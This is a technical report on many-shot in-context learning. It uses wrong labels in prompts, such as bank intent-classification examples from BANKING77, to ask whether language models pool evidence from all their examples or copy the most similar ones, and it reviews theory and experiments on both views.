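# Wrong labels in many-shot prompts as a test of whether language models pool their examples or copy the closest ones

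## In-context examples, shot counts and kinds of wrong label

Many-shot prompting is a way of setting a task for a large language model by putting hundreds or thousands of worked examples in its prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Suppose a bank does this to sort customer messages by intent, that is, by what the customer wants. The prompt holds 200 old messages, twenty for each of ten intents, and after each message comes a label naming the intent. At the end stands a new message, the query, which the model has to label. The clerk who labelled the old messages made mistakes, and 20 of the 200 labels are wrong. Here are three of the 200, with the query below them (the model sees only the first two columns):

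| Message | Label in the prompt | Right label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone took my wallet on the tram and my card was in it | lost or stolen card | lost or stolen card |
| Why did you charge me for taking out cash? | cash withdrawal fee | cash withdrawal fee |
| I topped up an hour ago and my balance hasn't moved | lost or stolen card | top up failed |
| *Query:* Topped up this morning, balance still hasn't moved | | top up failed |

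The third of the 200 messages is the most similar to the query, and its label, "lost or stolen card", is one of the 20 wrong ones. The correct answer is "top up failed". If the wrong labels are spread evenly, 18 of the 20 messages about failed top-ups are labelled correctly, so the prompt contains plenty of evidence for that answer. The model's answer depends on whether it pools the examples or copies the closest one.

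The set-up imitates BANKING77, a public dataset from *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), with 13,083 customer service queries under 77 intents, some of which partly overlap. A noise rate (the share of wrong labels, written ε) of 10% is realistic for such data. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) ran two automated checks on the 10,003 training messages and found that more than 1,400 of them, or 14%, may have wrong labels. Some of those labels may be correct, since automated checks can be mistaken. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people review the labels their algorithms had flagged in ten common test sets, and only 51% turned out to be wrong. If the same held for BANKING77, its true rate would be nearer 7%, though the comparison is loose because the checks differ.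 *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 8.0% to 38.5% for real-world datasets.

### From a few shots to thousands

Each labelled message in the prompt is a demonstration; "example" and "shot" mean the same thing. In-context learning means doing a task from demonstrations without any change to the model's weights, the numbers set in training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In their vocabulary, a zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as will fit. They deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from training.

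The formal set-up is short. In *Structured Prompting* (2022), a template turns each input and its label into a stretch of text $d_i$, and the prompt is $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_N$ one after another with the query $x$ at the end. The answer is the label $c$ to which the model gives the highest probability:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c P(c \mid d_1, \dots, d_N, x)$$

Nothing in the formula says how much each $d_i$ counts.

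For GPT-3, "as many as will fit" meant 10 to 100 demonstrations, because its context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) held 2,048 tokens, each a word or a piece of one. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 27.4 tokens per BANKING77 demonstration. GPT-3 had room for about 74 demonstrations of that length, too few for the bank's 200 messages, which would take roughly 5,500 tokens.

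Context windows then grew by a factor of at least 100, from a few thousand tokens to one million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024). Its experiments used prompts with as many as 8,192 shots. Even a window of 128,000 tokens holds 5,386 BANKING77 demonstrations, according to *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024). "Many-shot" has no exact threshold, but it usually means between a hundred and several thousand demonstrations.

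Extra demonstrations help considerably with text classification. When Bertsch and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with an 80,000-token window, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points over five datasets. In their runs with two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, accuracy levelled off early, and some of the improvement came from the models producing fewer labels that were not on the list. A model can learn the list of labels from a prompt without learning much about which message goes with which label, so a rising accuracy curve alone is weak evidence about how the model uses the labels.

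### One demonstration or two hundred

Language models move information between tokens through attention heads. For each token, a head compares it with the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of those earlier tokens' contents. When the model has to produce a label at the end of the query, a head can spread its weight evenly, with 0.005 on each of the 200 demonstrations, put nearly all of it on one, or do anything in between.

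However, a single head's attention weights are not enough to show whether the model pools its examples or copies the closest ones. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. By the later layers, the representation at one demonstration's label can already include information from earlier demonstrations, so a head that attends only to that label may still use information from many demonstrations.

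Induction heads are the best-understood heads that copy. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define them by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If A was followed by B earlier, then at the next A the head attends to that B and makes B more likely to come next. This takes two layers. A head in the earlier layer writes into each token a trace of the token before it, so B carries a trace of A. At the new A, the induction head finds the token with the matching trace and copies it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) covers a case close to the bank's prompt, a tiny model trained to label a query item from the item-label pairs before it. Two attention layers with one head each are enough for this task.

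Customers seldom send the same message twice word for word, so copying in the bank's prompt would need something looser than an exact match. Olsson and colleagues proposed a "fuzzy" or nearest-neighbour version, in which A and B need only resemble what came before, and suggested that it accounts for most in-context learning in large models. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as correlational for large ones. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole lexical units, not just single tokens, and that models use for tasks such as translating a word. This kind of copying is closer to what a model would need to match two differently worded complaints. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism in larger models is more complex than the two-layer account.

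There is also direct evidence against giving induction heads too much credit. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and tested them on prompts with ten demonstrations. In the models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task in compact form, were left intact. Disabling function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads cut accuracy substantially. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from a difference in measurement. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy, which is what matters for labelling. Yin and Steinhardt used only ten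 demonstrations, not 200, so their result does not rule out copying in many-shot prompts. It does mean that the induction head is best treated as a detailed model of how copying could work.

If the model pools its demonstrations, giving each a little weight, it should answer the query about the missing top-up with "top up failed" despite the mislabelled neighbour. It should also tolerate a larger share of wrong labels as the prompt grows. If it copies from the few most similar demonstrations, it should answer "lost or stolen card", and it should make mistakes wherever the closest demonstrations have wrong labels, no matter how many others are labelled correctly.

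### Kinds of wrong label

How well wrong labels can tell these views apart depends on how the experimenter makes them wrong.

In the simplest case, random label noise, the experimenter picks 20 of the 200 messages at random and gives each a wrong label. Under uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, every wrong label is equally likely. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the standard definition, in which a label from K classes stays correct with probability 1 − ε and changes to each wrong label with probability ε/(K − 1). With ten intents and ε = 0.1, a message about a failed top-up keeps its correct label with probability 9/10 and is labeled "lost or stolen card" with probability 1/90.

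People's labelling mistakes are rarely uniform. A clerk is far more likely to file a failed top-up under "pending top up" than under "lost or stolen card", just as someone labelling photographs confuses dogs with cats more often than with fish, an example from Song and colleagues. This is called class-to-class, or "asymmetric", noise. In its strictest form, all the errors in a class go to one other class. At the same 10% noise rate, two of the 20 messages about failed top-ups still have wrong labels on average, but both are labelled "pending top up", whereas under uniform noise they would most likely have two different wrong labels. Errors that agree are harder to outweigh for anything that adds up evidence across demonstrations.

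Song and colleagues also describe noise that depends on the input, so that unclear messages are mislabelled more often than clear ones. Real labelling errors are probably often of this kind. Such noise complicates this test because the labeller may make the same mistake on two very similar messages, and wrong labels then cluster among neighbours even if nobody planned it.

Targeted corruption gives wrong labels to the demonstrations most similar to the query. In the bank's prompt, the five messages closest to the query might all be labelled "lost or stolen card", with the other 15 wrong labels spread over messages about other intents. The noise rate is still 10%, but the closest message always has a wrong label, rather than one time in ten as under random noise. The experimenter mislabels only the closest five because mislabelling the closest 20 could remove every correct example of a failed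 top-up, and then a model that pools its examples would fail along with one that copies the closest ones.

Consistent relabelling changes every label without adding noise, because the label still follows from the message without exception. For example, the ten intents can be put in a fixed order and each renamed as the next on the list, so that "top up failed" becomes "lost or stolen card" in all twenty places. All 200 labels are then wrong by the old key but correct by the one the prompt sets up. The right answer to the query is now "lost or stolen card", and more demonstrations make the new rule clearer.

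Agarwal and colleagues ran this experiment on a set of financial news sentences, rotating the labels so that "negative, neutral, positive" became "neutral, positive, negative". With few shots, Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse than with the ordinary labels, but its accuracy approached the ordinary level as they added shots. So enough demonstrations can overcome the model's prior, meaning what it would have answered from its training alone. The result doesn't show whether the model pools its examples or copies the closest ones, because a model that copied the label of the nearest sentence would also use the rotated labels.

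With only two labels, random noise turns into consistent relabelling as the share of flipped labels approaches 100%. *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025) adds noise by flipping the binary labels of a randomly chosen share of the data. When half are flipped, the labels carry no information about the input, but when all are flipped, they carry as much as the correct labels did, with the two labels swapped. This matters when interpreting any report that a model "withstands" very high flip rates on a two-label task.

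### Two things called retrieval

The word "retrieval" turns up throughout this literature with two meanings, and they concern different stages of the process.

In example selection, a tool outside the model searches a large pool of labelled examples and puts those most relevant to the query in the prompt. The tool may be a trained network or BM25, an old search formula based on shared words, which *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) includes as a baseline. In-context retrieval happens inside the model, when its attention gives more weight to some of the demonstrations already in the prompt. This report counts only in-context retrieval as copying.

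Bertsch and colleagues found that choosing demonstrations with the search tool BM25 instead of at random raised accuracy on BANKING77 by 51.5 points when the prompt held one demonstration, and by 4.9 points when it held 1,500. This shrinking benefit fits both the pooling and the copying accounts. A random 1,500 will usually include some close matches, so a model that finds and copies them by itself would gain little from BM25, and so would a model that pools all 1,500.

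When labels are noisy, the effects of the two stages are hard to separate. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024, *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*) corrupted a pool of examples with uniform noise, then used a retriever to pick ten demonstrations for each query. The retriever judged all ten relevant, so a fall in accuracy could come from copying one mislabelled neighbour or from pooling all ten when several are mislabelled. The retriever can also make a model seem more robust to noise than it is. On a task of spotting hateful tweets, one of their two retrievers mostly chose tweets that weren't hateful, and Kang and colleagues link that choice to accuracy that was lower but fell less under noise. The bank's prompt avoids the problem because it uses the same 200 demonstrations for every query, so any preference for the close ones must come from the model.

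## The view that models combine evidence from every example

The pooling view holds that each demonstration in a prompt adds a little evidence and that the model combines all of it. In one version of this view, the model uses the demonstrations to infer which task it faces, then does that task. In the other, it fits a predictor to the demonstrations, much like fitting a line to data, and applies it to the query. Both versions lead to the same prediction about wrong labels, but working out how strong that prediction is takes some algebra.

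### Inferring the task

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues gave the first account of this kind in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Their account starts from the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the document's type early on. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. A prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then stops after Marie Curie, does not look like an ordinary document, but its pairs share a concept. A model that can infer concepts can infer this one and answer "Polish".

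In their formula, the model's answer is an average over all the concepts it knows:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The model weights each concept by its probability given the prompt. After $n$ examples, the prompt multiplies the weight of a wrong concept $\theta$, relative to the right one, by $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$, where $n \cdot r_n(\theta)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the prompt's probability under $\theta$ to its probability under the right concept. The probability of a prompt is close to a product over its examples, so this logarithm is close to a sum with one term per example, and this sum pools the evidence. If the average term is negative, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially, and Xie and colleagues prove that the error then falls to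 the lowest possible level as $n$ grows. The average is negative when each example gives more information about the concept than the model loses at the unnatural joins between examples.

The proof concerns an idealised model that matches its training text exactly. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues trained small ones on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. It did not rise when the training documents all came from a single concept, or when the prompts came from concepts outside the training set. This fits the theory, since Bayesian inference can only choose among the hypotheses it starts with. However, reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of a four-layer model by 10 to 40 points. Order would make no difference if the model were summing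 the evidence from each example, so it was at best roughly approximating such a sum.

The theory assumes that every example follows the right concept, so it doesn't directly apply to wrong labels. Its evidence term also covers the whole example, including the input, so a model could recognise a prompt full of bank messages as an intent-sorting task from the messages alone.

### Fitting a predictor

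*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes the version of this view in which models fit their examples. On the surface, an in-context learner works like any standard learning algorithm, taking in a training set and returning predictions. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that researchers train from scratch on numerical problems, because they can compute the best possible answer to these problems and compare it with the model's.

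Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on linear functions of 20 inputs. Each prompt gave examples of a new function $y = w \cdot x$ with hidden weights $w$, and the model had to predict $y$ for a new $x$. Least squares, the textbook method, recovers the weights exactly from 20 clean examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

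They also ran a test relevant to copying, in which they fixed the sign of each input coordinate across all the demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore lay in one corner of the space, while the query almost certainly lay in another. A model that looked up the nearest examples would do badly here, as averaging the three nearest neighbours did. But the transformer's error at 40 examples was only 0.004, so copying is a poor explanation for this model, at least.

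When Garg and colleagues added random errors to the outputs, the transformer stayed close to least squares except when the number of examples was near 20. With 20 examples, least squares has as many examples as unknown weights, so it fits every error exactly, and its predictions get worse before they improve. They saw the same bump in prediction error in the transformer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same architecture in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, but found the bump only in least squares, while the transformer improved throughout. Whichever result is right, adding an example does not necessarily reduce the harm from noise for a model that fits its examples.

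Cheng and colleagues compared six kinds of noise. With bell-curve noise, the transformer did about as well as without noise up to a standard deviation of 0.45. "Salt and pepper" noise, which leaves some outputs unchanged and shifts others by a fixed amount, is the most like a wrong label, and its limit was only 0.22. Training on noisy outputs made the models more robust to heavy noise, so how well a network pools bad data seems to depend partly on how much bad data it was trained on.

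Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked which textbook method a trained transformer most resembles. They trained models on prompts of 40 examples with eight inputs, and compared the predictions with those of nearest neighbours, single steps of gradient descent (adjusting weights a little in the direction that reduces the error), least squares and ridge regression. On clean data, least squares matched best. As they varied the noise and the depth of the network, the best match changed, and large, deep models came close to the Bayesian answer. Ridge regression connects the two versions of the view. It estimates the weights as

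$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ the outputs and $\lambda$ says how strongly to pull the weights towards zero. With bell-curve errors and a bell-curve prior on the weights, this is also what Bayesian inference gives, with a larger $\lambda$ for noisier data. The outputs enter the formula only through $X^\top y$, so the prediction is a weighted sum of all the labels in the prompt, and an error in one label moves the answer by that error times that label's weight.

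von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how attention could do such a fit. For a linear predictor $W$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for a query $x$ after one step is $\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$. A single layer of simplified attention can compute this prediction exactly, and the layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained converged to the same solution.

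The dot product $x_i \cdot x$ in the last expression is large when a demonstration resembles the query, so even here similar demonstrations count for more. Suppose that in the bank's prompt the closest message, which has the wrong label, has a similarity of 1 to the query, and the 18 correctly labelled messages about failed top-ups have a similarity of 0.5 each. The correct label then gets 9 units of support and the wrong label gets 1, so pooling produces the correct answer. But von Oswald and colleagues simplified attention by leaving out the softmax, the step that turns a head's comparisons into weights that add up to one. Softmax exaggerates differences in similarity, and with enough exaggeration the closest message outweighs the other 18. Pooling and copying are therefore two ends of one scale, and we can't infer a large language model's place on it from the result for simplified attention.

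Von Oswald and colleagues expected their finding to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models do anything similar. Researchers also disagree about the algorithm. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a faster method than gradient descent, one that also uses the curvature of the error. The disagreement matters little for wrong labels because both methods use every demonstration.

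### How much noise pooling can absorb

Take a task with two labels and two candidate rules, A and B, that give opposite labels for every demonstration. (Where the rules agree, a demonstration is equally probable under both and drops out.) Each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. If A is the true rule, a demonstration agrees with it with probability $1-\varepsilon$. So if $n_A$ demonstrations agree with A and $n_B$ with B, the labels have probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A}\varepsilon^{n_B}$ under A and $\varepsilon^{n_A}(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}$ under B. Dividing one by the other, taking logarithms and adding the prior gives

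$$\log \frac{P(A \mid \text{labels})}{P(B \mid \text{labels})} = \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + (n_A - n_B)\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The odds depend only on the margin $n_A - n_B$, which each demonstration changes by one. At 10% noise, each extra agreeing demonstration multiplies the odds by 9. At 30% it multiplies them by 2.33, and at 50% it leaves them unchanged.

The prior's contribution stays fixed as demonstrations are added. Suppose the model begins at odds of 1,000 to 1 against the true rule. The margin grows on average by $1-2\varepsilon$ per demonstration, so it takes about 4 demonstrations to cancel those odds at 10% noise, 20 at 30% and 344 at 45%. A strong prior can therefore make a pooling model appear to ignore the labels when the prompt is just too short.

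With an even prior, the model picks whichever rule agrees with more demonstrations. This is a majority vote, and it gives the same answer even if the model misjudges the noise rate, provided it takes the rate to be below one half. The vote goes wrong only if the share of wrong labels reaches one half, which means exceeding its expected value by at least $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, then gives

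$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le \exp\!\left(-2N\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)^2\right)$$

The limit is loose, so the table below also gives exact values from the binomial distribution. The last column shows the highest noise rate at which the majority is wrong at most 5% of the time.

| Demonstrations | Limit on error at 30% noise | Exact error at 30% noise | Noise tolerated at 5% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
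| 1 | 92% | 30% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 16.3% | 18.9% |
| 25 | 13.5% | 1.75% | 34.1% |
| 101 | 0.03% | 0.0013% | 41.9% |
| 1,001 | practically zero | practically zero | 47.4% |

The first row also describes a model that copies one demonstration. Under random noise, such a model is wrong 30% of the time (third column) and tolerates 5% noise (last column), however long the prompt is. For a pooling model, the tolerated rate rises towards one half as demonstrations are added. It falls short of one half by about $0.82/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations.

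On a two-label task, the tolerated rate of wrong labels rises by 37 percentage points between 1 and 101 demonstrations, but by fewer than six more between 101 and 1,001. An experimenter who compares a hundred shots with a thousand could therefore easily miss the increase, even if the model pools its examples perfectly.

This assumes the errors are independent. If a clerk makes the same mistake on every message of one kind, those labels act more like a single vote, and the real error is higher than the table shows.

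### More than two labels

With $C$ labels and uniform noise, the wrong labels split their votes. The correct label stays the most common as long as $1-\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon/(C-1)$, which works out as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{C-1}{C}$$

With enough demonstrations, a pooling model can therefore tolerate noise of up to 67% with three labels, 90% with ten and 98.7% with the 77 intents of BANKING77. Under class-to-class noise, where all the errors in a class go to one other class, the condition is $1-\varepsilon > \varepsilon$, so the ceiling is one half however many labels there are. If the errors spread evenly over $m$ wrong labels, the ceiling is $m/(m+1)$. A report that a model withstood 60% noise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many labels there were and how the experimenter chose the wrong ones.

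These ceilings assume unlimited data. In a finite prompt, the tolerable noise rate also depends on the number of demonstrations per label. A prompt with 1,500 BANKING77 demonstrations has about 19 for each of the 77 intents, roughly what the bank has with 200 messages and ten intents. If a model could tell which 19 demonstrations share the query's intent and chose the most common label among them, it would be wrong about 3% of the time under 30% class-to-class noise. Under uniform noise, its error rate would not reach 4% until the noise rate was around 70%. With class-to-class noise, its error rate would reach 5% at a noise rate of 32%, compared with 48% for a two-label task with 1,500 demonstrations.

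A task with many labels therefore puts the steep part of the rise in tolerance within the many-shot range. With 77 intents, 77 demonstrations give one per intent and a tolerance of 5%, while about 1,460 give 19 per intent and a tolerance of 32%. Lengthening the prompt shouldn't make a pooling model more tolerant if the number of intents grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

The count per label applies only when the model has to learn each intent separately. If it is choosing between two keys for the whole task, such as the ordinary meanings of the label names and a rotated version, every demonstration is evidence about the key, and all 1,500 count together. A model that can already recognize the "top up failed" intent may only need to determine which key applies.

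### Measuring how evidence adds up

Taken literally, the log-odds formula predicts implausibly high confidence. In the bank's prompt, 18 of the 20 messages about failed top-ups have the correct label. If the other two are both labelled "pending top up", the margin is 16, and at 10% noise the odds in favour of the correct label are $9^{16}$, or nearly two quadrillion to one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of the formula in which evidence builds up more slowly.

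They gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B between 0 and 128 demonstrations of a persona, such as a psychopathic one. Each demonstration was a question asking whether the model would say a certain statement, with the answer, yes or no, that fitted the persona. They also varied a second thing, activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards or away from the persona. In their account steering changes the prior and demonstrations supply evidence, and the two add up in the log-odds:

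$$\log(\text{odds of the persona}) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ the number of demonstrations, and $b$ the prior. The exponent $1-\alpha$ makes each further demonstration count for a little less than the one before. The four constants $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ were fitted separately for each dataset to 725 averages, covering 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths.

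Over five persona datasets, the correlation between the formula's predicted probabilities and the observed ones averaged 0.98 on data left out of the fitting. It was 0.96 on financial news sentences with rotated sentiment labels, the consistent relabelling that Agarwal and colleagues had used. The formula also predicted how many demonstrations the model needed before the persona became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Models from two other families and a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results. The effects of steering and demonstrations add up neatly, which is the best evidence so far that a language model's behaviour has the form of a prior plus accumulated evidence.

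The formula's fit is weaker evidence about what happens inside a single prompt. Only steering strengths were left out of the fitting data, so the formula was fitted to every prompt length and didn't have to predict a longer one. The fitted values were averages over 100 randomly drawn prompts for each length. If the model answered each prompt by copying one demonstration, the average could still follow a smooth curve, since longer prompts more often contain a close match.

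Above all, Bigelow and colleagues never mixed right and wrong labels. Their derivation assumes, as the majority vote does, that evidence depends on the number of labels that agree with a rule minus the number that don't, but in their persona prompts every label agreed. Carrying their formula over to noisy prompts gives an evidence term of $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}(1-2\varepsilon)$, and the number of demonstrations needed to reach even odds then grows by a factor of

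$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{-1/(1-\alpha)}$$

At 30% noise, this factor is 2.5 if evidence adds up fully ($\alpha = 0$) and 6.25 if $\alpha = 0.5$. Repeating the experiment with mixed labels could check the factor.

### Random examples and chosen ones

If each example has only a small effect, the choice of examples shouldn't matter much. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), from the Korean university KAIST and Google DeepMind, tested this on 18 datasets with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers filled prompts with 64 examples, chosen either at random or by one of four selection methods, and counted how often each method beat random choice by a statistically significant margin.

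| Selection method | All tasks (54 comparisons) | Classification only (15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most similar to the query | 5 | 3 |
| As varied as possible | 7 | 6 |
| Ordered from easy to hard | 3 | 2 |
| Only hard examples | 3 | 2 |

Each of the four methods won less than 15% of the comparisons, and together they won 18 of 216. Three newer selection methods did no better, and the order of the examples made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that with long prompts the problem is collecting enough examples, and choosing the best ones hardly matters.

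The results varied by task. Classification, the kind of task at issue here, accounts for 13 of the 18 wins, and choosing varied examples helped in 6 of 15 classification cases. The other tasks were translation, summarisation and reasoning. For translation and summarisation, the researchers ran each condition only three times, compared with ten for classification, so they could have missed a real but modest advantage. Where there was an advantage, it was often small. On BANKING77, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 87.8% with random examples and 88.6% with the best selection method.

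Copying would explain the success of random choice as well as pooling does, because a large random sample usually contains a close match. If a close match means one of the closest 1% of the available examples, 64 random examples include at least one 47% of the time, and 500 do so more than 99% of the time. If it means one of the closest 5%, 64 examples include at least one 96% of the time. Copying would also explain why the study found that choosing similar examples with BM25 helped mainly in short prompts.

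The researchers' analysis of the shrinking gap supports the same conclusion. They turned each example into a point in space, using a model that places similar texts close together, and measured the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. In almost every dataset, the hull of 64 examples had more than 80% of the volume of the full dataset's hull. A moderate random sample therefore covers most of the range of inputs, so a model that copies the closest examples would no longer benefit from help finding similar ones.

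However, the hull is a crude measure of whether a query has a close neighbour. A query can lie well inside it and still be far from every example, much as a point in the middle of a ring is far from the ring. Sixty-four points also enclose no volume in a space of 64 or more dimensions, and text representations usually have hundreds, so the measurement was probably made in fewer dimensions, where messages look closer together than they are. The 64 examples also can't cover all 77 intents in BANKING77. At least 13 intents had no example in the prompt to pool or copy, so the model could only have got those right from its prior. The researchers say it is an open question why selection matters so little.

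More experiments of this kind with correct labels wouldn't settle whether models pool their examples or copy the closest ones, because the closest example and the majority would nearly always give the same answer. Wrong labels can make the two differ. The same study did corrupt some of its examples, which did little harm when fewer than a quarter were noisy, but a low overall error rate can't show whether the remaining errors fall on the queries whose closest examples are mislabelled.

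## The view that models copy from the most similar examples

On the copying view, a longer prompt helps mainly because it is more likely to contain an example close to the query. Bertsch and colleagues hold a version of this view, which they call "retrieval in-context". In their account, attention selects the relevant examples from the prompt, and the model gains little from using the other examples to interpret each one.

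The experiments used five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels, including BANKING77, and one dataset of chat summaries. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters: three versions of Llama 2 with context windows of 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy with randomly chosen examples is an average over ten draws, with 250 queries per dataset. These models could answer only with labels from the list of allowed labels, so a rise in accuracy can't come from fewer invalid answers.

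### Cutting the links between demonstrations

Normally each demonstration attends to all those before it. Bertsch and colleagues reasoned that if the model mainly retrieves, removing most of these links should do little harm. They divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each demonstration attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt. They included the first block because models tend to attend heavily to the start of a text, whatever it contains, and work badly when they can't. The query could still attend to every demonstration.

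With blocks of 50 demonstrations, Llama 2 kept 95% of its normal accuracy on BANKING77, and the figure was similar on the other datasets. With blocks of fewer than ten, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Bertsch and colleagues then fixed the block size and added more blocks. When blocks held about ten or more demonstrations, this raised accuracy greatly, even though each demonstration could attend to no more of the others than before. They concluded that long prompts help by offering more relevant examples to retrieve, rather than by helping the model learn a better boundary between the classes.

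They also compared several ways of restricting attention, using 500 BANKING77 demonstrations in ten blocks of 50:

| What each demonstration could attend to | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Everything before it | 80.0% |
| Own block, first block, two previous blocks | 77.5% |
| Own block, first block, one previous block | 75.1% |
| Own block and first block | 62.2% |
| Own block and one previous block | 51.2% |
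| Own block only | 18.7% |

The blocks in the second row are only partly isolated. The last demonstration in a block can attend to 199 others, as many as are available in the bank's whole prompt: 49 in its own block, 100 in the two before it and 50 in the first. Information can also reach more distant blocks through intermediate ones, because attention runs again in every layer. At two blocks per layer, it needs four layers to get from the second block to the tenth, and this Llama 2 has 32.

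Only the fourth and last rows prevent such relaying, and accuracy is much lower in those rows. The model may lose something useful when demonstrations can't draw on one another, or it may work badly under a restriction that was absent from its training. The same two explanations could account for the collapse with very small blocks. Pure copying doesn't predict that collapse, since a model that only copied would just need each message tied to its own label.

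A bigger problem with inferring copying from the block test is that the query could attend to all 500 demonstrations, so the model could still have pooled them at the last step. Von Oswald and colleagues built a single step of gradient descent out of simplified attention. The step's prediction is a sum over demonstrations, and each term depends only on the query and that demonstration's input and label. A model that worked this way would pool all 500 and lose nothing when the links between them were removed. Fitting in several steps would be harmed more, because between steps the model has to update its representation of each demonstration using the others. The block test is therefore evidence against methods that need to encode the demonstrations jointly, but not against pooling in general.

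Zou and colleagues also object that the test covered only classification and that the comparison may be biased because block attention gives the model access to more demonstrations.

An experimenter can rule out pooling at the last step only by limiting what the query can attend to. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to doing this. Its method processes groups of demonstrations once and stores the result, then retrieves some of the groups for each query. It keeps on average more than 95% of the accuracy of the best method compared in the paper, so a query doesn't need most of the demonstrations if a search tool has picked the relevant groups. A model that can attend to the whole prompt might still use the rest.

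### What the closest examples contribute

On BANKING77, BM25's advantage over random selection shrank from 51.5 points to 4.9 as the prompts got longer. In the longest prompts, random selection never scored more than 5 points below BM25 on any of the datasets. The shrinking advantage is consistent with the copying view, but it doesn't distinguish copying from pooling.

With a medium-sized prompt of 100 demonstrations, which filled its window, the 4,000-token Llama 2 reached 56.4% with random examples and 92.4% with examples chosen by BM25. The 80,000-token version reached only 88.0% with 1,750 random examples. However, 100 random messages leave out about a quarter of the 77 intents. BM25's hundred probably include many messages with the right intent, so a plain majority vote among them might also do well.

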